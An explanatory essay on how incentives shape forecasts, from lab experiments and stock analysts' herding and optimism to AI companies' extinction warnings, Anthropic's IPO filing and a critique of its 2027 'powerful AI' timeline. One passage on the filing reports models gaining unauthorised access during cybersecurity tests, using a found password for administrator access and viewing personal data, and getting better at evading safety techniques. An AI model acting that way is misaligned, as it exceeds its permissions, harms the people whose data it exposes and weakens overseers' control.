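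Meloso and colleagues varied the strength of the public evidence. In one version, six of the ten balls in each urn had a blue core. Six of the nine balls with orange shells across the two urns had orange cores, so a reporter who saw an orange shell and faced a trusting evaluator would do best by telling the truth. In the other version, eight of the ten balls in each urn had a blue core. Only three of the seven balls with orange shells had orange cores, so a reporter who saw an orange shell would look better informed by saying "blue".

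The main experiment had 94 participants and 64 rounds. Reporters chose a plan before each draw. Once they had some experience, they planned to tell the truth 49% of the time when public evidence was weak and 37% of the time when it was strong. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction. But about 41% of reporters mostly misreported in both versions, 30% were mostly truthful in both, and only 15% switched as the theory predicts.

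Even when public evidence was weak, reporters misreported about half the time, although honesty would have earned them slightly more given how evaluators actually behaved. To test whether distrust was the reason, Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with computers programmed to treat every report as truthful. The share of plans to report truthfully rose to about 66% when public evidence was weak and hardly changed when it was strong. Being believed therefore increased honesty only when the reporter's private signal was more likely than not to be right.

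Human evaluators also misjudged when to be suspicious. When most cores were blue, reports of "blue" were usually correct whether or not they were honest, and evaluators seem to have mistaken this accuracy for honesty. After a wrong report of "blue" in that version, they estimated, on average, a 30% chance that the urn was informative. Given how often reporters misreported, the correct estimate was 44%.

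The experiment is direct evidence that people hide private information to protect a reputation, because Meloso and colleagues knew what each reporter had seen. It did not include a contest, so it can't confirm the desire to win one, the motive that seemed to dominate in the *Business Week* survey.

### Overconfidence and different starting points

Without a contest, Ana would sincerely publish 2033.8 if she thought her experiments were 62% more precise than they are. The *Business Week* forecasters would sincerely reach a weight of 0.27 only if they overestimated the precision of their signals by a factor of about 2.4.

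Overconfidence on that scale is plausible. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* (2024), Broer and Kohlhas studied forecasts of American inflation from 1970 to 2020 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which publishes forecasts without names. In the model they fitted to these data, forecasters treat their private information as more than five times as precise as it is. The forecasters also gave probabilities, which allowed a direct check of their confidence. Ranges that should have contained actual inflation 95% of the time contained it only 85% of the time, or 72% by another method.

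The same forecasters revised their forecasts too much. For each percentage point they raised an inflation forecast, it ended up about 0.2 points too high on average. If competition for clients caused this, the excess should be smaller among forecasters at large companies outside finance, who presumably have less to gain from fame. But it was about 0.38 points per point of revision both inside and outside finance. This is evidence against a purely strategic explanation, although some forecasters may give the survey the same numbers they publish elsewhere.

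Broer and Kohlhas's strongest argument against the contest model is that the survey forecasters' errors could be predicted from public information. In the model, Ana gives too much weight to her experiments, but they are as likely to point to a later date than the public estimate as to an earlier one. Her errors should therefore average zero whatever the public estimate is, and nobody should be able to predict them from public information. In the survey, forecasters reacted too strongly to the previous round's average forecast and too weakly to changes in unemployment and the exchange rate. The probability of finding the whole pattern by chance was below one in a thousand. Models in which forecasters only exaggerate their private evidence, whether from strategy or overconfidence, can't explain this pattern.

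Broer and Kohlhas propose that forecasters also underrate what other people know. This can make them ignore published figures that reflect other people's judgment, because they consider those figures unreliable, but it can also make them overreact. Suppose Ana thinks her rivals give their private evidence a weight of 1/4, when they really give it 1/2. If the consensus moves by two years, their evidence has moved by four years on average, but she will conclude that it has moved by eight. The precision of the published figure determines which effect is larger. Company managers in New Zealand have no reputation as forecasters to protect, but their answers to a survey implied that they thought their own inflation forecasts were about 45% more accurate than other people's.

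Marinovic and colleagues concede that differences in forecasters' prior beliefs could also have inflated the estimate of exaggeration. They cite work by Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann, who found that economists disagreed most about distant years, for which private information is of little use. Differences in prior beliefs are therefore likely to matter a great deal in forecasts of AGI, where people disagree about basic questions such as whether current methods can produce it at all.

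Overconfidence probably affects AGI forecasts too. Broer and Kohlhas cite research by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who found that overconfidence was more common in tasks that rely heavily on judgment and give feedback only after a long delay. Forecasting AGI has both features to an extreme degree, so an unusually early or late date may well reflect overconfidence even when the forecaster has an audience to please.

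## Herding and optimism among stock analysts

Stock analysts, most of whom work for brokerages, forecast the earnings per share of the companies they follow. Companies report earnings every quarter, so these forecasts can be checked more often than forecasts of national growth, which have one outcome a year. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, used a database of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages, covering forecasts for American companies from 1983 to 2000. The database shows where each analyst worked, so researchers can compare analysts' forecasts with their careers to see whether employers reward accuracy, agreement with other analysts, or optimism.

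### Copying the first forecaster

Analysts publish one after another, so each can read the earlier forecasts. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue that managers who make investment decisions in turn and care about their reputations may copy an earlier decision and ignore good private evidence. The same argument applies to forecasters. It assumes that good forecasters tend to agree, even when wrong, because they see the same evidence, while poor forecasters' opinions are mostly noise.

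Suppose half of all analysts are good. The good ones all see the same evidence about whether a company's earnings will rise or fall, and it is right 80% of the time. The others might as well toss a coin, and nobody knows who is good, including the analysts themselves. One analyst has predicted a rise, and a second is about to publish. If investors take both forecasts at face value, they will later put these probabilities on the second analyst being good:

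| Second analyst's forecast | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagrees with the first | 53% | 13% |

An analyst who is wrong alone looks very bad, because two good analysts would never have disagreed. If both make the same wrong forecast, investors will think the same evidence may have misled two good analysts. The second analyst to make a forecast can therefore protect their reputation by agreeing with the first.

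Now suppose the second analyst's evidence points to a fall and is as reliable as the first analyst's, so a rise and a fall are equally likely. Predicting a fall would leave the second analyst with an expected reputation of 33%, while copying the first forecast would raise it to about 56%. The second analyst will therefore predict a rise whatever the evidence shows. If later analysts do the same, twenty matching forecasts may contain only the first analyst's information.

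If good analysts made independent mistakes, investors would judge the second analyst only by whether the forecast was right, and copying would bring no advantage in this example. But analysts may herd even without shared mistakes. Marinovic and colleagues note that an earlier forecast is itself evidence, so copying it can be the best way to be right.

### Bold forecasts by young analysts

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared analysts' forecasting records with whether they lost their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

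Young analysts appeared to respond to this. In a 1998 draft of the paper, Hong and colleagues reported that younger analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more than older analysts did.

Young analysts might also stay close to the consensus because they know less, but that wouldn't explain why bold ones lost their jobs more often than equally accurate colleagues. Analysts seem to take more risks once their reputations are secure. Dismissals alone can't explain why older analysts were bolder, since dismissing bold newcomers would leave the cautious ones behind. The evidence on departures has a weakness because, as Hong and Kubik point out, it is hard to find out what happens to analysts who leave the profession, and some may have left for better jobs.

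Lamont found that older economists also made bolder forecasts, and that these were less accurate. But in a study of stock analysts cited by Marinovic and colleagues, Michael Clement and Senyo Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Brokerages that dismiss bold newcomers may therefore be losing useful information.

### Why similar forecasts do not prove herding

Forecasts can be similar because forecasters have the same information. Devenow and Welch (1996) make this point about investors, who may all buy the same fashionable stocks because they have heard the same news.

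Honest forecasts also cluster when private information is poor. Suppose a company's earnings typically differ from the public estimate by 10 cents a share, and each analyst's private evidence is typically wrong by 30 cents. An honest analyst should give that evidence a weight of a tenth. The forecasts will then typically lie within 3 cents of their average, but miss actual earnings by more than 9 cents. Honest analysts can therefore produce the combination of close agreement and large errors that some researchers have taken as a strong sign of herding.

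In *Who herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati developed the test that uses only the direction of forecasters' errors, so it doesn't rely on how similar the forecasts are. It averages the share of forecasts above the consensus that turn out too high and the share of those below it that turn out too low. An average above 50% suggests that forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

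Averaging the two shares removes the effect of shocks that hit every company. Suppose an unexpected recession makes 70% of honest forecasts too high, whichever side of the consensus they are on. Then 70% of those above the consensus are too high and 30% of those below it are too low, so the average is still 50%. Optimism shared by all analysts cancels out in the same way, so the test can detect exaggeration among biased analysts but not the bias itself.

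Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts exaggerate, making forecasts too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information. The bias was smaller when analysts had more information. This is compatible with the career evidence, because young analysts may exaggerate less than older ones for fear of losing their jobs, while analysts as a group still exaggerate. As with economists, overconfidence could produce the same pattern.

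Researchers don't always know which consensus a forecaster had seen. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* deals with this problem by using an Israeli survey of companies' inflation forecasts that controlled what participants learned about the consensus. The paper also found exaggeration, although less when inflation was low.

Analysts may behave differently when they recommend stocks. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer. They conclude that analysts herd and that investors, knowing this, pay more attention to those who break away. But such a recommendation may also move prices more because it is more surprising. The evidence for herding would be stronger if researchers could compare recommendations with a clear outcome, as they can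 with earnings forecasts.

### A reward for erring on one side

Partisan bias arises when a forecaster loses less by erring in one direction than in the other, whatever the consensus is. Brokerages have reason to prefer high forecasts, because their investment bankers want to sell new shares at high prices and their brokers earn commission when clients buy. Analysts also depend on company managers for information, and managers like optimistic forecasts.

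Suppose an analyst expects earnings of $1.00 a share, with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and the employer considers each cent of underestimation three times as bad as each cent of overestimation. The analyst's best forecast is then about $1.07, which has a 75% chance of being at least as high as actual earnings. If the standard deviation were 40 cents, the best forecast would be about $1.27. The same incentive therefore produces a larger bias when the outcome is more uncertain.

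Averaging more forecasts doesn't help if all the analysts have this incentive, because the average will still be 7 cents too high. Investors who know about the bias can subtract 7 cents from every forecast, but then an analyst who honestly publishes $1.00 will seem to expect only 93 cents. This gives honest analysts a reason to inflate their forecasts too.

Hong and Kubik tested whether brokerages reward optimism. They couldn't see salaries, so they counted a move to one of the ten most prestigious brokerages as a promotion and a move from one of those to a less prestigious brokerage as a demotion. They used three years of forecasts to rank each analyst's accuracy against others who followed the same companies. An analyst's optimism score was the share of their forecasts that were above the other analysts' average, and the most optimistic tenth scored about 65% or more.

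| Analysts | Chance of promotion | Chance of demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | No significant difference |
| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most optimistic tenth, controlling for accuracy | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Most pessimistic tenth, controlling for accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only 2.7% of experienced analysts at less prestigious brokerages moved to a more prestigious one in a given year, and being in the most optimistic tenth added about 2.5 percentage points to their chances. That estimate is only just statistically significant, so optimism may not have helped more than accuracy did.

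Differences across time and companies support the idea that brokerages wanted analysts to promote stocks. Being among the least accurate tenth of analysts raised the risk of demotion by 8.1 percentage points up to 1995, but by only about 4.6 points during the stock market boom that followed. Accuracy also seemed to matter less, and optimism more, when analysts covered companies whose shares their own brokerage had recently helped sell to the public. The statistical evidence for these differences was weaker than for the main results.

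Hong and Kubik's optimism score counts how often an analyst's forecasts are above the consensus, not how far above they are. An analyst could therefore earn a reputation for optimism by forecasting slightly above the consensus for most companies, without making the bold forecasts that endanger young analysts' careers.

None of this shows that analysts published forecasts they didn't believe. In the 1990s, the brokerage Merrill Lynch hired Henry Blodget after Jonathan Cohen left. Cohen's valuation models didn't support the figures that technology companies' managers gave. Press accounts that Hong and Kubik cite describe Blodget as more willing to go along with managers' projections, but he may have been sincerely optimistic.

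### What happens when a stock loses an analyst

Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, used mergers between brokerages to test whether competition reduces analysts' optimism. If two merging brokerages each employ an analyst who covers the same oil company, the new firm usually needs only one of them. The company then loses an analyst for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects. Comparing popular and neglected stocks would be a poor test, because the prospects that attract many analysts may also make them optimistic.

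After such mergers, forecasts for the affected stocks became more optimistic, which suggests that competition had been reducing the bias. This may be because clients can spot an inflated forecast more easily when they have others to compare it with. Competition may help less if every competitor gains from the same error. Personal reputation can also reduce bias. Marinovic and colleagues cite Lily Fang and Ayako Yasuda's finding that it limited the effect of analysts' conflicts of interest.

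### Party affiliation and growth forecasts

Forecasters can lean in a fixed direction even when nobody pays them to. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) studied nearly 40 years of data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, which, unlike most surveys, publishes the forecasters' names (Lakdawala, *Even professional economists can't escape political bias*). They inferred which party each economist favoured from political donations, voter registrations and past jobs in politics.

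Economists who favoured the Republicans forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher when a Republican was president, relative to those who favoured the Democrats. Republican economists' forecasts were also less accurate under Republican presidents, so better information can't explain their optimism. The gap appeared in forecasts of growth but not of inflation, unemployment or interest rates.

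Kay and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in belief. Growth is harder to predict than the other figures, so economists rely more on their prior views, including views about which party's policies work. Republican economists became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, which fits this explanation. An economist who wanted to help a party might also be expected to make the forecasts for unemployment and inflation more favorable, since voters care about both. But they might instead distort only the growth forecast because it is the hardest to check. The study therefore makes sincere bias more plausible than deliberate bias, but doesn't rule out deliberate bias.

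Some forecasters may deliberately bias their forecasts for political reasons. *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, a working paper on the 2016 Brexit referendum, models a forecaster who favours one side and must choose between swaying voters and keeping a reputation for honesty. After a referendum, nobody can check the forecast for the option that lost.

### Hiding the consensus at Estimize

Estimize is a website where professional analysts, students and other amateurs forecast company earnings. Until late 2015, users could open a page showing everyone else's forecasts before making their own. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) compared forecasts by users who had looked at this page with forecasts by users who hadn't. For the same company and quarter, those who had looked were about 0.7 cents more accurate. But when everyone looked first, the average forecast was about 3.8 cents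 less accurate than when nobody did, which is a large difference given that the median error of the average was 3 cents.

Users who looked at others' forecasts may have had less information of their own, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the website in 2015. They hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks. They paired each "blind" forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the others. All users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts.

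Individual blind forecasts were slightly worse, by about 0.2 cents, but their average beat the average of the paired forecasts in 62 of 103 cases. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.0001 of this happening by chance, but the usual calculation gives about 0.02. This still favours blind forecasting, but much less decisively.

In a pilot covering 13 companies, users who had made forecasts without seeing anyone else's could revise them as soon as they saw the others. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. However, for most of those ten companies the original average was closer by half a cent or less, and for one of the two it was further off by almost 3 cents. Across all 13 companies, the average error was about 23 cents both before and after the revisions.

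In a 2015 draft, Da and Huang explain how seeing other forecasts can help each forecaster and harm the average. Suppose three people forecast in turn, and each has independent evidence with an expected squared error of 100. If they can see earlier forecasts, the second and third give half the weight to their own evidence and half to the average so far:

| Expected squared error | Working alone | Seeing earlier forecasts |
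|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 100 | 100 |
| Second forecaster | 100 | 50 |
| Third forecaster | 100 | 41 |
| Average of all three forecasts | 33 | 46 |

The later forecasters do better because they use other people's evidence as well as their own. But the first person's evidence now makes up 62.5% of the average, so any mistake in it has too much influence. This can happen even when everyone reports honestly, because the consensus is useful evidence and can change what people believe.

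Da and Huang call this herding, but even the users who had looked tended to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. A forecast 10 cents above the consensus was on average about 4.2 cents too high if the user hadn't looked at the page, and 1.5 cents too high if the user had. Estimize's points system may have encouraged exaggeration, because it gave disproportionately large rewards for bold forecasts that proved right, although it also penalised bold forecasts that proved wrong.

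Da and Huang identified the users whose forecasts others viewed most often, and found that later forecasts moved towards theirs. These users were no more accurate than anyone else, so their early mistakes could persist in the final average.

Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015. Before then, its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time. Over the following year, that rose to 64% for the same stocks. The improvement was smaller for stocks with more than 30 forecasts. Other changes may have contributed, but the result agrees with the experiment. Estimize called the blind forecasts "unequivocally better" on its blog, according to *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (Greenbaum, 2019).

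### Collecting independent forecasts

An organiser who wants an accurate average should ask experts for their forecasts before showing them anyone else's. The experts can then see the other forecasts and revise their own, as long as the organiser keeps the originals. The revised forecasts may be better individually, but the originals contain more independent information. Organisers don't need to hide everything, since Estimize users who couldn't see each other's forecasts could still see past earnings and the Wall Street average.

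This is harder for AGI because most experts have already seen prominent forecasts. An organiser could instead ask what evidence each expert relies on. If twenty experts all cite the same trend in computing power, their agreement is much weaker support for a forecast than twenty separate lines of evidence would be.

Hiding the consensus from forecasters does not reduce partisan bias. A hundred experts who all gain from predicting early dates can answer independently and still produce an average that is too early. Organisers also need forecasters with differing interests, and should record each forecaster's employer so that readers can compare the forecasts of people who gain from predicting early dates with everyone else's.

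## What AI companies, safety researchers and sceptics gain from their forecasts

Hong and Kubik could follow thousands of stock analysts from job to job and see whether employers promoted the optimists. Nobody has similar records for AI forecasters, so claims about their motives rest on less direct evidence. Such claims became common in September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Critics replied that such warnings help sell AI.

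### Incentives in both directions

Each group has reasons to sound more alarmed than it is and reasons to sound calmer:

| Group | Reasons to forecast earlier or more dangerous AI | Reasons to forecast later or safer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Early dates attract capital, staff and political influence | Talk of danger invites regulation and lawsuits, and missed dates are embarrassing |
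| Safety researchers | Funders and managers pay for work on risks they take seriously | False alarms cost credibility, and criticising an employer can cost a job |
| Sceptical commentators | Those who dismiss AI look foolish if it keeps improving | Their readers and allies expect scepticism |

Executives have very large sums at stake. Anthropic's seven cofounders have a combined stake of $200 billion (Gerut 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*), so a 1% change in its value would be worth about $2 billion. They have pledged to give 80% to charity, about $112 billion, though they can change their minds (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Even founders who keep the pledge gain from a high share price, because they will have more to give away.

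By November 2026, Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A forecast that AI will soon do most skilled work makes that spending look prudent.

Talk of danger is less clearly profitable. After the September warning, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The investor David Sacks wanted Anthropic to pause its plans to sell shares to the public, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has forecast early dates, which may help to raise money. But he also puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1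 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Safety researchers compete for resources, even inside AI companies. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A safety team has a better case for a bigger share if it can persuade managers that the danger is large.

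Sceptics have interests too. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic tells investors about the risks to themselves and neglects people whom AI has already harmed. In the article he cites a register of 103 AI risks that he created, which competes for attention with fear of extinction.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

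Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned because both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The announcement had 104 million views within a day (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

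Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research into making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Coxon described what other people think could happen by 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability for a period ending in 2036. A reader could easily merge the two statements and wrongly conclude that Anthropic's head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10% or more. Neither statement shows what most AI researchers believe, as a survey could.

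Hubinger's 10% estimate would be hard to refute even after ten years. It implies a 90% chance that humanity survives, while a sceptic who put the risk at zero would put that chance at 100%. Humanity's survival would therefore favour the sceptic's estimate over Hubinger's by only 10 to 9.

### Why a warning might work as advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI. He says the most valuable companies in history need people to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. People who believe AI could do that, he suggests, will also believe it can handle their work emails.

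People discount ordinary advertisements because they know the seller wants their money. An AI company's warning about its own product seems to go against the company's interest, so people may believe what it implies about the product's power. Nobody can check a warning about the next decade before deciding whether to invest. Such a warning may also attract staff who want to prevent a disaster, and some critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation that would keep out competitors.

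Anthropic has itself linked safety to sales. In a draft document for investors, it said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI, The Straits Times reported. It also released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called in an essay for pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

Some of the harshest critics of AI companies object to their conduct but think the danger is real. The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accuses the companies of warning the public about AI that improves itself while promoting it to investors as a competitive advantage. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about extinction, *What could be more topical on the EAF* sets out a similar charge, that Anthropic quietly weakened its safety commitments over time.

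Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and doesn't claim that the warnings are insincere, but he describes them as part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. If Ball is right, the people who give these warnings sincerely believe them but are mistaken.

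Evidence that warnings increase demand for AI doesn't establish that people give them for that reason.

### Separating motive from belief

We can test the second claim by looking for people who gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superintelligence in a 2014 book, and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. Neither ran an AI company. Serazio points out that the current warnings resemble an open letter from March 2023, which preceded hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He means that the alarm isn't new, but the timing also suggests that the investment didn't create it.

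Early warnings provide less evidence about Anthropic's leaders. Amodei was already running the company in 2023 when he signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a passage that Willison quotes, the journalist Kevin Roose describes dread as "a dominant theme" of his conversations with Anthropic's staff that year. The staff may have been sincere, but they knew they were talking to a journalist. The early history shows that the idea that AI could cause extinction didn't begin as marketing, but it doesn't show whether companies later found the idea useful.

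If companies thought that fear of extinction sold AI, some would presumably use it in their advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials are stronger evidence about how companies sell to consumers than about how they raise money, because companies may expect investors to respond to different messages.

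Aircraft manufacturers and drug companies also sell powerful technology, but they try hard to look safe rather than suggesting that their products could kill everyone. This makes the sales pitch argument less plausible but doesn't refute it. A defender could answer that investors doubt whether AI can repay what companies spend on it, whereas nobody doubts that aircraft fly. A warning that exaggerates AI's power might therefore help an AI company, even though a similar warning would only hurt an aircraft manufacturer.

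Costly acts are better evidence of belief. Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) also reports that he gave up his equity to leave. Someone who thought the warnings were just marketing would have had good reason to stay two more months. Coxon gained fame, but he also said he was leaving the AI industry, where that equity and his skills were worth most. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

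A resignation shows what one person believes, but it's unclear how much it reveals about the people who stay. They might doubt the danger, or they might share Coxon's fears and think leaving would only help less careful competitors. Coxon said researchers continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Since people could stay out of either sincerity or self-interest, staying doesn't show which one motivates them.

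Hubinger kept his job, so he lost less by his statement than Coxon did. But the statement was awkward for his employer, Anthropic, which had announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of the documents it needed to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). A company trying to use fear to advertise its power would hardly want a senior researcher to admit that it lacked a plan to control its future products.

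### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, called Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in it. In September, the website The State of AI pointed out that Anthropic had been able to discuss extinction for five years with few consequences for itself, and that its officers and directors would soon have to sign a document about the company's risks.

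Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The risk section had about 69,800 words, roughly 30% of the total, according to Chakravorti. Risks took up about 80 of 261 pages in an earlier draft, compared with about 38 of 277 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to give investors such extreme warnings.

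However, the filing's wording about extinction is cautious. In the main sentence, quoted in full in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence gives no probability or date, and it presents the danger as a concern some people have raised. Amodei and Hubinger have both publicly given probabilities of at least 10%.

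Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible in the filing and downplayed the danger "quite a lot". If Anthropic's leaders thought that fear of extinction attracted investors, they had good reason to emphasise it there. Instead, they began with the benefits of AI, such as faster scientific progress, economic growth and cures for major diseases. This is evidence against the sales pitch argument as an explanation of how Anthropic raises money.

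The cautious wording could have legal reasons, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's directors privately think the risk is lower than Amodei does. A general warning already offers some protection from lawsuits, and opponents could quote a specific probability in court. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", so its warnings carry a legal risk as well as a possible commercial benefit.

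Securities law gives companies an incentive to list too many dangers, much as brokerages gave analysts an incentive to overestimate earnings. Investors may sue over a danger that the company left out, but they have little reason to sue over one that never materialised. The length of Anthropic's risk section is therefore weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

Specific admissions are more informative, because a false one would be easier to expose. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed system settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic reported no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond the tasks it had set. It also told investors that its models had become better at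 getting around some safety techniques, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. These disclosures support the claim that developers may find it harder to keep control of more capable models, though they do not yield a probability of extinction.

The warnings did not deter investors. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold for $83, raising $81.3 billion, and rose another 17% on November 19, the first day of trading. This doesn't show that the warnings helped, because there is no identical company without warnings to compare. It is also weak evidence of what investors think of the risk, since a shareholder who correctly expects extinction can't profit from selling.

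### What a motive shows about a forecast

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears an expert give a warning. The expert would give the warning with a probability of 90% if the danger were real. How far the reader should change their mind depends on how likely the expert would be to give the same warning if there were no such danger:

| Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Reader's estimate after the warning |
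|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 45% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 5% |

In the last row, the expert's incentives are so strong that a warning is equally likely whether or not there is danger. The reader learns nothing from it and should return to their original estimate of 5%. A warning would justify a lower estimate only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger. Critics who show that a company profits from warnings therefore give readers a reason to ignore those warnings, but not a reason to think that AI is safe.

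The same calculation applies to reassurance. An investor in AI who would call it safe whatever the evidence provides no information by doing so. But a forecast can be true even if some of its supporters would gain from others believing it. Both the claim that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% and the claim that it isn't have such supporters, and one of the two must be true.

Motives matter most when readers have to take a forecast on trust. Hubinger's post gave a number without the calculation behind it, so his interests and knowledge affect how much weight it deserves. When a forecaster explains the reasoning, or predicts something that others can check, readers can examine the forecast itself. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined Anthropic's most prominent timeline in this way.

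### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

In late 2025, Anthropic was the only AI company Greenblatt knew of with an official timeline for AGI. Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI", which Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The company could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

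In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt compares three versions of the prediction:

| Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | It "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House science office, March 2025 | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |

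The blog post has the strongest wording, though Anthropic attributed the claim to Amodei's essay, which was much more tentative. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25% or less. A forecaster who only wrote "could" would never clearly be wrong. The stronger version may have been an attempt to attract attention or just a careless summary, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

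The gap between the company's forecast and its employees' views is also hard to interpret. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, co-founders Amodei and Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI so soon, although many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Founders have more to gain than most employees from forecasting early dates, but people who sincerely expect rapid progress are also more likely to found an AI company.

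To make the prediction testable, Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. He inferred that powerful AI would be able to do almost all AI research and development without human help, the research that people at most companies can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI systems clearly can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, he will consider the prediction false.

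He then worked backwards from March 2027 to find out what would have to happen first. He took the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario and compressed it to about 60% of its length. This produced a series of milestones for AI systems working inside an AI company:

| Date | What AI would be able to do | Effective speed of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Most tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times normal |
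| June 2026 | Most tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Most tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Humans no longer needed |
| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research and development | Humans no longer needed |

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row. His main reason was the trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete, which suggested much slower progress than the milestones require. He also expected AI to do worse on messy work inside companies than on tests with clear answers, and thought the last few skills needed for full automation might take a long time.

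Faster engineering wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Greenblatt estimated that if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because it also depends on things like computing power. He thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering was automated.

The objection he took most seriously was that the trend covered too short a period to be very reliable, because eighteen months earlier AI could hardly do software engineering on its own. He therefore gave some weight to much faster progress.

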